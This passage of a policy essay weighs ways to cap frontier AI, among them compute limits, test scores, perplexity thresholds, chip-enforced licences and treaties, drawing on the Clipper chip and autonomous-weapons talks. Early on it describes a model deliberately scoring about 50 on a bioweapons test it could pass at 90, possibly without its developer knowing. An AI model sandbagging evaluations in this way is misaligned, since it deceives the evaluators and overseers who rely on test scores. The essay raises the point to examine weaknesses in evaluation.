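Testing what a model can do avoids many of these problems. A test of hacking skill would reflect gains from efficient pretraining, distillation and fine-tuning, and the testers wouldn't need to know which of these methods the developer had used.

However, the score depends heavily on how the tester runs the model. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI's o3 did significantly better when it could use tools, and that Anthropic made its ordinary Claude model a much stronger programmer by connecting it to other software. A regulator who tests a model without tools may therefore approve one that becomes dangerous once a customer adds them. Many of the benchmarks that once measured progress have also become obsolete, according to *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026).

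A legal limit based on test scores gives developers a reason to make their models score badly. Suppose a rule restricts any model that correctly answers more than 60 of 100 multiple-choice questions about biological weapons. A model able to answer 90 correctly could deliberately get 40 of those wrong and score about 50. The tester would notice if it got every question wrong, because random guessing among four options gives about 25, but a score of 50 looks like the model's real ability. A model that recognised the test might lower its score this way without its developer's knowledge.

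A guarantee processor could run a multiple-choice test and check the answers against a key, which requires no judgement. It could not easily mark an essay on how to grow a virus, or assess whether an agent's attack on a practice network would work on a real one. Those tasks need an expert or another capable AI, so for most dangerous skills the chip would have to rely on a signed certificate from a testing laboratory.

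### OpenAI's perplexity proposal

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) that developers should instead compare their models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text it has not seen before.

Suppose the text is "Happy birthday to Maria", and the model has already read the first word. It gives "birthday" a probability of 1/2, then "to" a probability of 1/2, then "Maria" a probability of 1/16. Multiplying the three gives 1/64. Perplexity is the typical uncertainty per word, and since 4 × 4 × 4 = 64, the perplexity is 4. On average, the model was as unsure as if it had been choosing among four equally likely words. For *N* tokens with probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, where *n* = *N*, the general formula is

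perplexity = (1 / (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ))^(1/*N*)

A better model might use an earlier mention of the writer's sister, Maria, to give the name a probability of 1/2, which would lower the perplexity to 2. Small improvements in prediction can therefore require a model to track facts, follow an argument or understand how a program works, which is why Pachocki treats the score as a sign of general ability.

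Researchers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, also called the loss. With natural logarithms, the two models above would score 1.39 and 0.69. OpenAI measures its models on its internal source code, according to KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026). GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) reports that a model that scored about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics, and that OpenAI expects further transformative abilities at scores between 0.70 and 0.68.

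Pachocki wants developers to agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements. They would promise not to exceed a limit until they understood their models better and had better tools to monitor them. He did not say where the first limit should be or when it should take effect, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*.

A perplexity limit has a big advantage over a cap on operations because it would account for improvements in pretraining methods. If a developer finds a more efficient way to pretrain, the model predicts text better and its perplexity score improves, even though the number of operations stays the same.

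A score does not show what a model will be able to do. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk whom Mowshowitz quotes, said that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which scores. OpenAI could link a score of 0.76 to "groundbreaking mathematics" only after it had built the model. Anyone who sets a limit at 0.70 is therefore guessing what models above and below it can do.

### Kaplan's reply

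Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, responded on 4 December by publishing the company's scores. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss "an excellent research tool" but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit, which are listed in oaoage's Japanese summary of his reply, *Anthropic の研究* (2026). First, loss does not reflect the gains from reinforcement learning. Second, a developer can shift it by changing how it trains or tests the model. Third, a limit on loss would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which may be the more dangerous way to improve a model.

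The summary's figures strongly support the first objection. They compare pretraining loss (lower is better) with an overall capability index (higher is better).

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, even though o3 was the more capable model. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss, but their capability index scores rose from 130 to 133 and then 140.

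In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* (2026), Ivanov measured the perplexity of the pretrained models behind 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. He then fitted a formula that predicted a model's score on a similar index from its perplexity and release date. At the same perplexity, a model released a year later scored 6.9 points higher. That is 52% of the 13.3 points a year that the best open models gained overall.

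If the same holds for the leading companies, a perplexity limit would at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure that it does, especially since companies that could not improve pretraining would put more effort into everything else. Halving the speed could still be worthwhile, but the limit would not mark a fixed level of danger, because capabilities could keep growing at half speed after models reached it.

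The second objection, about shifting the score, is partly fixable. Models divide text into tokens differently, which changes the score. Suppose one model treats "unhappy" as a single token and gives it a probability of 1/4, while another splits it into "un" and "happy" and gives each a probability of 1/2. Both give the whole word a probability of 1/4, but the first has a perplexity of 4 and the second a perplexity of 2. Averaging over characters instead of tokens removes the difference, and Ivanov made a similar correction. He also found that his main result hardly changed whether he used code, web pages or other text, which answers a common complaint about OpenAI's use of code. Companies would still need to test on the same text. Kaplan says that for now outsiders can compare only how fast each company's scores are falling.

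Deliberate cheating is harder to fix. Ivanov points out that a model that never writes the letter Z could otherwise be as capable as any, but has infinite perplexity because it gives some real words a probability of zero. A developer could cheat less obviously by mixing the model's predictions half and half with random guesses, then remove the guesses after the test. This would roughly halve the probability of each correct word and so roughly double the perplexity. A score of 0.76 would become about 1.45, far worse than GPT-3.5's.

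### Could a chip measure perplexity?

The measurement is easy to compute and requires no understanding of harm. A guarantee processor would run the model on a test text, record the probability the model gave to each correct token, and average the logarithms. For a model with a trillion weights and a text of 10 million tokens, this takes about 2 × 10^19 operations, or roughly three hours on one H100 at full rated speed.

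Ensuring that the test was fair would be harder for the processor. If the text were stored on every chip, someone would eventually extract it. A developer would want a bad score, and could train the model to predict that text poorly. To avoid this, an inspector could send new text for each test, much as attestation uses a new random number each time. The processor would also need to verify that it was testing the real model, at the right stage of training, with no randomness added to its predictions. Attestation could confirm which weights the processor tested, but not that the score reflected the model's full ability.

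Computation is the easiest of these quantities for a chip to measure, because every useful operation runs on the hardware. Perplexity and test scores reflect a model's abilities better, but they depend on how the model behaves during the test.

Kaplan would combine indicators of overall capability, a model's ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. This combination seems to describe the danger better than any single number, but it is also the least suitable for a chip. Only people inside a company can judge how much faster its research is going, and a chip can't check what they report.

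### A fixed limit or an adjustable one?

A fixed limit is simple and hard to manipulate, but it goes out of date, and how it should change depends on its purpose. Ansari reports that training computation for leading models has been doubling about every six months, and cites a recommendation by Erben and colleagues to raise the EU threshold tenfold, to 10^26. Raising it makes sense if the aim is to single out the few most advanced models, although at that pace leading models would reach the new threshold in about 20 months. If the aim is to keep AI below a certain level of danger, the threshold should fall as methods improve.

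A treaty could offset a threefold yearly gain in efficiency by automatically dividing the cap by three each year. A cap of 10^26 operations would fall to 10^22 in a little over eight years. One H100, at 40% of its rated speed, could do that much computing in about five months, so a rule written for giant data centres would by then cover a single chip in a university. If efficiency actually improved fivefold a year, the cap would still be about 13 times too loose after five years.

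Alternatively, someone could change the number as evidence comes in. The AI Act allows the EU threshold to change but sets no formula for changing it. On 30 November, OpenAI's leaders proposed more broadly that companies accept limits on how intelligent AI becomes, with safeguards in place "before each step up", as Constantin (2026) summarises it in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. The limits could loosen as human abilities and confidence in safety grew, according to Faisal (2026) in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*. Tying each step to evidence is more sensible than tying it to the calendar. But somebody has to decide when the evidence is good enough, and Lorica notes that companies held at a limit could spend the time finding better ways to train. The first step after a pause might then be very large.

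Small changes to the limit could greatly help or hurt particular companies. Suppose two developers measure perplexity on the same text, and the leader has reached 0.76 while its rival has reached 0.82. A limit of 0.75 would stop the leader almost at once and give the rival time to catch up, while a limit of 0.70 would let the leader move further ahead. Either limit could be defended on safety grounds, because nobody knows what a model at 0.72 will be able to do. Whoever chose between them would also be choosing which company stayed ahead, and if chips enforced the limit, the losing company could not simply ignore the decision.

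## Can countries agree on what AI must not do?

Countries have agreed on broad principles for AI several times, but most of the diplomacy so far has established only what they all want to prevent. A limit that hardware could enforce also needs a shared definition of the machines and actions it covers, and a shared number or test that shows when someone has broken it.

In the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Needs a Ten Commandments* (2026), Rafael Reif, a former president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, proposes that every nation that develops AI accept a short "moral floor". His examples are that humanity keeps ultimate authority over AI, and that AI must not evade oversight, deceive, cause harm or exploit the vulnerable. Few governments would object to any of these rules, but the rules can conflict. Drechsler and Plump's program lies to an attacker to protect someone in hiding,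 which breaks the rule against deception to keep the rule against harm. Two countries could sign Reif's list and still disagree about whether that program was allowed.

### A rule about nuclear weapons

In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Suppose two countries turn this into a treaty with the rule "AI must not control a nuclear launch". In country A, an AI system analyzes radar and satellite data, reports that an attack is under way and recommends a response, and the president has ten minutes to decide. In country B, the president decides to launch without AI advice, but an AI system then chooses the targets and an officer presses a button to confirm them. Both countries can claim that a human controls the launch, and each can accuse the other of breaking the treaty.

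The disagreement is about which steps require human control. Since the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, American policy has been to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing the president's decision or carrying it out. The 2024 joint statement covers only the decision itself, so it leaves open how much of the advice can come from a machine.

Even with an agreed definition, the countries would need a test. For example, they might require an official to examine the original sensor data for at least five minutes before any launch. That rule is precise, but it would use up at least half of the president's ten minutes. Checking compliance would also mean letting foreign inspectors near some of a country's most secret computers.

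Hardware can help with part of this. Since the 1960s, the United States has fitted nuclear weapons with coded locks called permissive action links. These locks enforce a permission rule without needing a definition of AI. They can confirm that someone or something entered the right code, but not that a person understood the situation and made the decision.

### What the Moral Machine measured

*The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018), the largest study of moral preferences about machines, is often cited as evidence that people disagree too much to write common rules. Its website showed visitors a driverless car whose brakes had failed. The car could stay on course or swerve, and someone would die either way. Each visitor judged 13 of these dilemmas. The site collected about 40 million decisions in ten languages from people in 233 countries and territories.

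The dilemmas varied nine factors, including the number of people at risk, their age, sex, fitness and social status, and whether they were crossing the road legally. Because the site combined these factors at random, the researchers could estimate how much each one affected the choice. Visitors most strongly preferred saving humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. They saved younger people over older ones about three times in four.

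The researchers then compared the 130 countries with at least 100 participants and found three clusters. The Western cluster contained North America and much of Europe, the Eastern one included Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, and the Southern one was largely Latin American. The Eastern cluster had a much weaker preference for saving the young than the Southern one did. The Southern cluster had a much weaker preference for saving humans over pets.

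This makes it hard to design a chip that ranks harms. Giving "save the young" a high priority would please some cultures more than others, and so would any other ranking.

The Moral Machine experiment is weak evidence that states cannot agree on narrow limits. The clusters of countries mostly shared the same preferences but held them with different strength. The participants were volunteers who found the website, and many were young men, so they did not represent their countries. The dilemmas also forced people to choose who should die. *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* (Bigman and Gray, 2020) added the option of treating the two groups equally, and most people chose it. Germany's ethics commission on automated driving had taken a similar position in 2017, when it rejected any distinction by age or other personal features.

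Later studies have also found both agreement and disagreement. In *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries by 70,000 participants* (2020), Awad and colleagues asked about three ways of sacrificing one person to save five. People in every country ranked the three in the same order of acceptability, but the share who approved of each one varied widely between countries. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues had 1,500 people from 75 countries talk to 21 language models and rate the answers. The ranking of the models depended partly on whose ratings the researchers counted. Such disagreement matters for how a chatbot should discuss abortion or religion, but much less for whether it should help make nerve gas.

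The 193 members of the Chemical Weapons Convention have agreed to ban chemical weapons, including nerve gas, even though their governments have very different moral and religious traditions. The convention defines these weapons as toxic chemicals, unless they are for permitted purposes such as medicine. It also sets numerical limits. For example, a country may keep no more than one tonne in total of the most dangerous listed chemicals for those purposes. Inspectors can visit a factory and measure what it holds. The members did not have to agree on why poisoning people is wrong, or settle other moral questions, to adopt these rules.

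### Ten years of talks on autonomous weapons

The longest-running attempt to define a limit on machine decisions concerns weapons that choose their own targets. Countries have discussed them in Geneva for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. They set up a formal expert group in 2016, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, has called these weapons "politically unacceptable and morally repugnant" since 2018, according to UNODA's *What are LAWS?*. Many governments want a binding treaty, but the convention's members decide by consensus, so any of the 128 can block one.

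The experts met formally for 30 days between 2024 and 2026 to work on a draft that the Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, kept revising. The December 2025 version, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), defines an autonomous weapon as one that can "identify, select, and engage a target, without intervention by a human operator". The group argued about almost every part of this definition.

One argument was about whether to define an autonomous weapon by its purpose or by its abilities. Suppose a ship has a gun that normally waits for an officer's approval but also has an automatic mode. If the definition depended on the gun's main purpose, its owner could say it was not an autonomous weapon. The group considered such wording and rejected it, according to the United Nations transcript of a meeting just before the final text was adopted. The definition depends on what a system can do, as In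 den Bosch stated for the record. An ability is easier to check than a purpose, though software could add the ability to a weapon after an inspection.

Another was about who has selected the target. If a commander selects a particular column of five tanks and a missile divides its warheads among them, a person has chosen the group. If the commander tells the missile to attack any tank it finds in a valley, the missile chooses the targets. In den Bosch explained that the second case stays within the definition. The distinction is sensible, but it depends heavily on how precisely the commander has to identify the column.

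"Control" was the hardest word to agree on, and countries eventually accepted it without agreeing on what it required of them. In March 2026 the American delegation rejected "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead, as Varella (2026) reports in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*. On 4 September the group adopted by consensus a text that refers to both control and human judgement. Turkey accepted it but said that these words set no new legal standard and do not require constant human control. At a meeting the following week, Russia's delegate said that human control was important but that each state should decide what form it takes, according to the United Nations transcript, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Austria's delegate complained that a few countries had forced fundamental changes at the last minute.

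Some of the clearest limits were dropped from later drafts. In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross asked for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. It also asked to restore a rule from earlier drafts that would allow attacks only on things that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. Under this rule, a machine would still need to recognise a tank, but it would not need to work out whether a bus was carrying soldiers or schoolchildren at the time.

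On 21 November 2026 the convention's members did not agree to negotiate a binding treaty. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes this to opposition from major military powers, including the United States and Russia, although campaigners counted 98 states that supported a binding agreement or were open to one. The expert group will instead draft an agreement during 2027 and 2028, and the members will then decide whether to make it binding.

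The December draft included a call for states to restrict how long a weapon operates, the area it covers and the number of attacks it makes on its own. A machine could enforce these limits. For example, a governor on board a drone could limit it to three attacks within one hour inside a set square on the map, and signed firmware could stop the drone from changing those settings by itself. But the draft contained no figures, so each army would choose its own. An accelerator in a distant data centre could not enforce such limits, because it could not detect that its output was guiding a drone.

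### The statements of late 2026

Talks between the United States and China have moved faster, partly because they have defined less. After a summit in September, the White House said the two presidents had agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that when they met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, they discussed superintelligence but not a specific definition of it.

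The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the next day that the leaders had agreed on human involvement in military AI. *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI* (Faisal, 2026) quotes two versions of the rule from the same interview. In the first, humans should be involved in any military decision AI makes, while in the second, AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". An AI system that shot down a single incoming drone without human approval would break the first rule but probably not the second.

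China said that it and the United States should keep AI "always under human control", according to Thorbecke (2026) in *The AI arms race has a new front*. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) found that none of the written statements released after the talks mentioned the agreement on military AI. Neither government has explained how the agreement would work, as Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

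None of this gives a chip anything to enforce. The two countries could make it enforceable by listing the actions that count as "major" and requiring a weapon's computer to receive two officers' signatures before each one. The computer would then only have to check the signatures. The countries would still have to persuade each other that every weapon contained such a computer.

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, announced on 9 November, comes a little closer. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, promised to allow outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), the call sets no deadlines or common limits on risk, and the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.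 A chip could block a large model that lacks a signed certificate from an outside tester, but the signatories would first have to replace "where appropriate" with a list of models and tests.

On 23 November Guterres asked countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). He was asking them to start work, and his request contains no limit that a chip could enforce. The deadline looks very ambitious, given that the weapons talks took ten years to produce a non-binding definition of one kind of machine. The framework also needs US cooperation, but Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) had reported Trump's opposition to global rules four days earlier.

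Countries could agree on a framework faster if it began with a measurable limit, such as a cap on the compute used in training runs. Governments have already written compute thresholds into law, and a cap would not require them to define "control" or "harm". They would still have to agree on the size of the cap, which would affect who keeps a lead in AI.

### Checking each other or sharing a ruleset

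If countries did agree on a number, chips could help them keep to it in two ways, which Onni Aarne and James Petrie compare in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*. The paper assumes that most advanced chips contain guarantee processors.

In a verification-based agreement, the chips produce evidence but don't stop anyone. Suppose the countries agree that nobody will train a model with more than 10^26 FLOP. Each country's chips produce signed records of their work, and the other countries check those records. A government can still order a larger run, but the records will either show it or be missing, and the other countries can then retaliate or abandon the limit themselves.

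In a ruleset-based agreement, every chip carries the same rules and stops at 10^26 FLOP. No country can change the rules alone, because an update needs signatures from all or most members. A government that wanted to leave would have to make new chips without the rules, which would take long enough for the others to notice and react.

The ruleset is harder to leave, but it is also harder to write because all three parts of the agreement have to be precise enough for a computer to apply. A verification-based agreement can include vaguer promises, such as testing powerful models for dangerous abilities, because people can read the results and argue about them. Aarne and Petrie suggest combining the two approaches, with chips blocking a few kinds of training outright and countries sharing test results for other powerful models.

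Either kind depends on chips that rivals trust. A government might suspect a hidden back door in a design from another country, and people have long speculated that the US National Security Agency planted weaknesses in two encryption standards. For two hostile blocs, Aarne and Petrie propose putting two guarantee processors in each device, one from each bloc, built to the same specification. All data passes through both, and the device locks if their outputs differ. A back door in one processor would be useless without a matching one in the other. With the second processor, the security parts might add 10% to the cost of each chip instead of 5%, and the blocs would still need an enclosure that both trusted.

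A government could also hide chips, for example by claiming that it had lost 20,000 accelerators in a fire and moving them to a secret site. If the chips needed regular licences, the other countries could ask for proof that nobody was issuing licences for the lost ones.

A country that is behind in AI needs a reason to accept a limit that might keep it behind. The leading country could provide that reason by copying its best model onto the other country's sealed chips. The other country could then use the model in private but could not extract the weights or remove the safeguards, and the leading country could not take the model back.

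### Would a country gain by cheating?

A common objection is that any agreement would collapse because each side would gain by breaking it first. Aarne and Petrie answer with a simple model of two rival powers. Keeping the agreement is worth 1 to each of them. Winning an unrestrained AI race is worth *W*, and losing it is worth 0. The race ends in a catastrophe for both sides, also worth 0, with probability *d*. If there is no catastrophe, the side that broke the agreement first wins with probability *p*. Breaking the agreement is therefore worth, on average,

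*W* × (1 − *d*) × *p*

and neither side gains by breaking it if this is less than 1.

As an example, Aarne and Petrie take *W* to be at most 1.5 and *d* to be at least 0.1. They base their figure for *d* partly on a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine-learning researchers, in which the median answer gave at least a 5% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. They reason that the risk would be higher in a race, especially if it includes wars between great powers. With these figures, the agreement is stable as long as *p* is below 0.74.

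The table shows the results with *W* = 1.5, *d* = 0.1 and *p* = 0.6. If both sides break the agreement at once, each has an even chance of winning the race. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's.

| | B keeps the agreement | B breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps the agreement | 1, 1 | 0.54, 0.81 |
| A breaks it | 0.81, 0.54 | 0.675, 0.675 |

A does better by keeping the agreement if it expects B to keep it (1 versus 0.81), and by breaking it if it expects B to break it (0.675 versus 0.54). Each side should do whatever it expects the other to do. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag together but will each chase a hare if they doubt their partner. Verification helps by giving each side a good reason to expect the other to comply.

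The result depends heavily on the numbers. If cheating stays hidden long enough to raise *p* to 0.8, breaking the agreement is worth 1.08 and the agreement fails. If a government values winning at 3, breaking it is worth 1.35 even when going first gives no advantage. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that their conclusion is sensitive to *W* and say that a higher risk of catastrophe could compensate. They also state that the agreement is stable for any *p* if *d* is greater than 1/*W*, but their formula gives a threshold of 1 − 1/*W*. With *W* = 3 and *d* = 0.5, their stated condition is met, yet breaking the agreement with *p* = 0.8 is worth 1.2.

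The most questionable assumption is that losing the race is as bad as a catastrophe. Most governments would rather be the weaker power than be destroyed. If losing is worth 0.5 instead of 0, the agreement in the example is stable only when *p* is below 0.61. Aarne and Petrie accept that a more realistic value would make cheating more tempting, but they expect their general conclusion to hold. It does hold in this example, but by a much smaller margin.

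The same calculation applies to joining. With the original figures, a country that already has an 80% chance of winning would expect 1.08 from racing and only 1 from signing. Its rivals could offer trade or other concessions that made the agreement worth 1.1 to it. It might also sign without concessions if it believed the risk of catastrophe was above about 17%. Each government would rely on its own estimate of the danger, so two governments looking at the same evidence could reach opposite decisions.

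The model also gives a reason to prefer verification to a ruleset, although a ruleset looks stronger. If a country breaks a verification-based agreement, its rivals can start racing as soon as they find out, which keeps *p* close to 0.5. If a country secretly finds a flaw that frees its own chips from a common ruleset, its rivals' chips are still bound, and it could refuse to sign the update that would release them. That might raise *p* to 0.8 or more. But such a flaw may never be found, and the formula omits the chance that an attempt to cheat fails. A verification-based agreement could also collapse more violently, because every country would have unrestricted chips ready.

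Aarne and Petrie assume that both sides can recognise a breach, which is a risky assumption when definitions are vague. Suppose a treaty forbids AI to act alone in "major" military actions, and each year there is a 5% chance that one side does something it considers minor and the other considers major. If the other side leaves the treaty when this happens, there is a 40% chance that the treaty will end within ten years, even if neither side means to cheat. Extra inspections could repair some of these disputes, as Aarne and Petrie suggest. A cap on operations would cause fewer disputes, because the two sides would be arguing about a count rather than the meaning of a word.

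## Who would control the keys?

Whoever holds the signing keys for a hardware governor can stop other people's computers. A regulator could shut down a company's chips without a court order or the company's cooperation by not renewing its licences, because the chips halt when their allowance runs out. It could do the same to a foreign hospital or bank that relied on licensed chips. Even a hint that next month's licences might be late could win a trade concession.

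Few countries would hold the keys at first, because few make advanced chips. In an interview with Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, Cullen O'Keefe calls this an "extraordinary power" in the hands of a few democracies in East Asia, Europe and the United States. He thinks they could use it legitimately, by setting rules for computing that would benefit any country that chose to join. Countries that had no part in writing the rules may be less confident that the power would be used this way.

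A government can already switch off AI systems without any mechanism on the chip. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models, according to Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026). Anthropic could not check the nationality of so many users, so the order in effect shut the models down worldwide. The article summarises Alan Rozenshtein's argument that the US government has enormous power over advanced AI but no coherent legal standard for when to use it. Chip licences would extend that power to computers whose owners an American order cannot reach.

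### How many signatures should a rule change need?

The FlexHEG design requires several key holders to sign any rule change, so that a single abusive holder can't change the rules alone. Cryptographers call this an *m*-of-*n* scheme, where *m* is the number of signatures needed and *n* is the number of key holders. Suppose five countries hold keys. If three signatures are enough, any three countries can impose a rule on the other two. If all five must sign, no country can have a rule imposed on it, but any one of them can block an urgent change, such as closing a loophole that someone is using to train a forbidden model.

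To compare the options, suppose each country has a 10% chance of being unreachable or unwilling to sign in an emergency. Suppose also that each country's key holder has a 10% chance of being bribed, hacked or coerced into signing an abusive rule.

| Signatures needed (of five) | Chance that an emergency change fails | Chance that an abusive rule passes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001% | 41% |
| 2 | 0.05% | 8.1% |
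| 3 | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| 4 | 8.1% | 0.05% |
| 5 | 41% | 0.001% |

Suppose five countries hold keys, the chip needs four signatures to accept a change, and each country independently has a 10% chance of not signing. The chance that at least two don't sign, which would block the change, is 1 − 0.9^5 − 5 × 0.1 × 0.9^4, or 8.1%.

Requiring three signatures keeps both risks below 1%. Four might still be better if an abusive rule would do much more damage than a delay. A designer could also let two countries order a halt that ends after a week unless four confirm it. The chip would then have to prevent the same two from renewing the halt indefinitely.

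These figures assume that the five countries act independently, which is unlikely. If three of them are allies that always vote together, and there is a 10% chance that somebody captures the whole alliance, then a three-signature rule has a 10% chance of abuse instead of 0.9%. Requiring four signatures would lower that to 1.9%, because whoever captured the alliance would also have to capture one of the two outsiders. But either the alliance or the two outsiders together could then block any change. The choice of countries therefore matters at least as much as the number of signatures.

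*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) suggests letting a chip run if any one of several major states has signed its licence. A hospital's chips would then shut down only if all of those states refused to sign, so the hospital would be protected if its country fell out with one or two of them. But a smuggler would also need only one friendly government to keep smuggled chips running.

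### Safeguards against abuse

Aarne and Petrie accept that a worldwide system for controlling computing would have "significant potential for abuse", and most of their safeguards limit what the key holders could do. The simplest is to leave out the off-switch and use the chips only for verification. Aarne and Petrie think an agreement limited to verification would add little to governments' power, because the user always knows what the chip is reporting and can refuse to report it. That is probably right for a state dealing with other states, but a company that could lose its business by refusing its own government would have much less choice.

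If the chips do enforce rules, Aarne and Petrie would put the mechanism only in specialised AI chips, not in phones or other personal devices. They would also have countries commit to using it only against genuine threats to international security, and write protections into national laws or even constitutions.

Some mechanisms leave the key holder less room to discriminate. For example, a chip could lock itself unless it was close enough to an approved server. The operator could cut off a whole region by turning off the server there, but could not single out one newspaper's or opposition party's chips from others nearby.

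As another safeguard, a permanent set of basic rules would let an unlicensed chip keep doing small or approved jobs. Aarne and Petrie would set the limit for small jobs at the computing power criminals could get anyway, for instance from ordinary consumer chips, so the exemption should add little security risk. Approval of a job would be irrevocable, so a hospital could keep using an approved model to read scans even if its chips lost their licences.

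Ideally, the original rules would also block certain kinds of abusive rules in future, but Aarne and Petrie doubt that this is technically feasible. For example, a chip could reject any update that named a country, but an update that listed the serial numbers of every chip in that country would have the same effect.

Their broader defence is that governments will build such a system only if they decide AI is as dangerous as nuclear technology, and would then impose some kind of oversight anyway. In that case, hardware that several countries control together might be more private and more transparent than the alternatives. This is a good reply to someone who already expects strict controls, but it is less convincing if the mechanism is introduced earlier for a narrow purpose, such as catching smugglers, and governments later find other uses for it.

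### The Clipper chip

The United States government has already tried to promote a chip to which it held the keys. In April 1993 the Clinton administration announced the Clipper chip, which would scramble telephone calls to protect them from eavesdroppers. The National Security Agency (NSA) had designed it so that police with legal authorisation could still understand the calls.

Each chip had its own secret key, and the government kept a copy in two parts. The National Institute of Standards and Technology held one part and the Treasury Department held the other. Someone with both parts could work out the key, but either part alone revealed nothing about it. In a simplified example, if the key were 1011 and the Treasury's part were a random number, 0110, the institute's part would be 1101, which has a 1 wherever the other two numbers differ.

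This was a two-of-two scheme, but both key holders belonged to the executive branch, as did the FBI, which would often request the keys. Civil liberties groups objected that the government was asking people to trust it not to abuse its access. Cryptographers objected that the encryption method was secret, so outsiders could not check it, and that a store of everyone's keys would attract thieves. Companies expected foreign customers to avoid equipment that let the US government eavesdrop. Criminals could avoid it too, since using the chip was voluntary. The government argued that strong encryption without such access would make legal wiretaps useless.

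In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, found a technical flaw in the chip. At the start of each call, the chip sent a block of data containing the key for that call, in a form that only the government could read. The receiving chip would not work unless the block had a valid checksum, a short number that depends on the rest of the data. But the checksum was only 16 bits long, with 65,536 possible values, so a user could generate random blocks until one passed. This took Blaze's equipment about 42 minutes on average. The other chip would accept the false block, but the police would find no usable key in it. With a 64-bit checksum, the search would have taken more than 20 billion years at the same speed.

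Few people bought the chip. The Justice Department was the only large customer for phones containing it, and the scheme had effectively ended by 1996.

A thief who stole a licensing key could issue licences to chips that shouldn't have them. That would defeat the regulator, but it wouldn't stop anyone's chips or expose anyone's data, whereas stolen Clipper keys could have let a thief listen to private calls. The key for changing the rules is more dangerous, because a thief could use it to sign a rule that stopped every chip at once. A 2024 proposal for chip licences warned that criminals might exploit a badly built switch, according to a summary on Slashdot. The Clipper chip's other problems apply more directly to chip licences, especially the one about foreign customers.

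### China's dispute with Nvidia

On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain whether its H20 chip contained a backdoor, a hidden way for an outsider to access or control it. Nvidia had designed the H20 for the Chinese market to comply with American export rules. The regulator pointed out that members of the US Congress wanted exported chips to report their location, and said American AI experts had described Nvidia's tracking and remote shutdown technology as mature. It published no evidence of a backdoor.

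Nvidia denied that its chips had a backdoor. On 5 August its chief security officer, David Reber, published a blog post, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.*, which rejected building backdoors or kill switches for any government. Reber argued that hackers would eventually find and use them, that a single point of control is also a single point of failure, and that they would destroy trust in American technology. He cited the Clipper chip as a warning. He did not object to services that find or wipe a lost phone, because the owner chooses to use them.

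Both sides had other motives. Beijing wants Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips, and Nvidia wanted to keep its Chinese customers and avoid new legal duties at home. But China's suspicion was reasonable even without evidence, because the Chip Security Act had been before Congress since May. A buyer has to consider what a chip does today and what future laws may require its maker to do.

Reber's argument is strong against secret access or a switch that one party controls, but weaker against a published design that needs several countries' signatures. Nvidia's position has also shifted since then. In November 2026 the company decided to require newer overseas cloud providers to run location software. The software cannot stop a chip, but the requirement is hard to describe as leaving the choice to the owner.

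China continued to object in July 2026, when it denounced three chip measures proposed for the annual American defence bill as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

### Can an open design remove the fear of backdoors?

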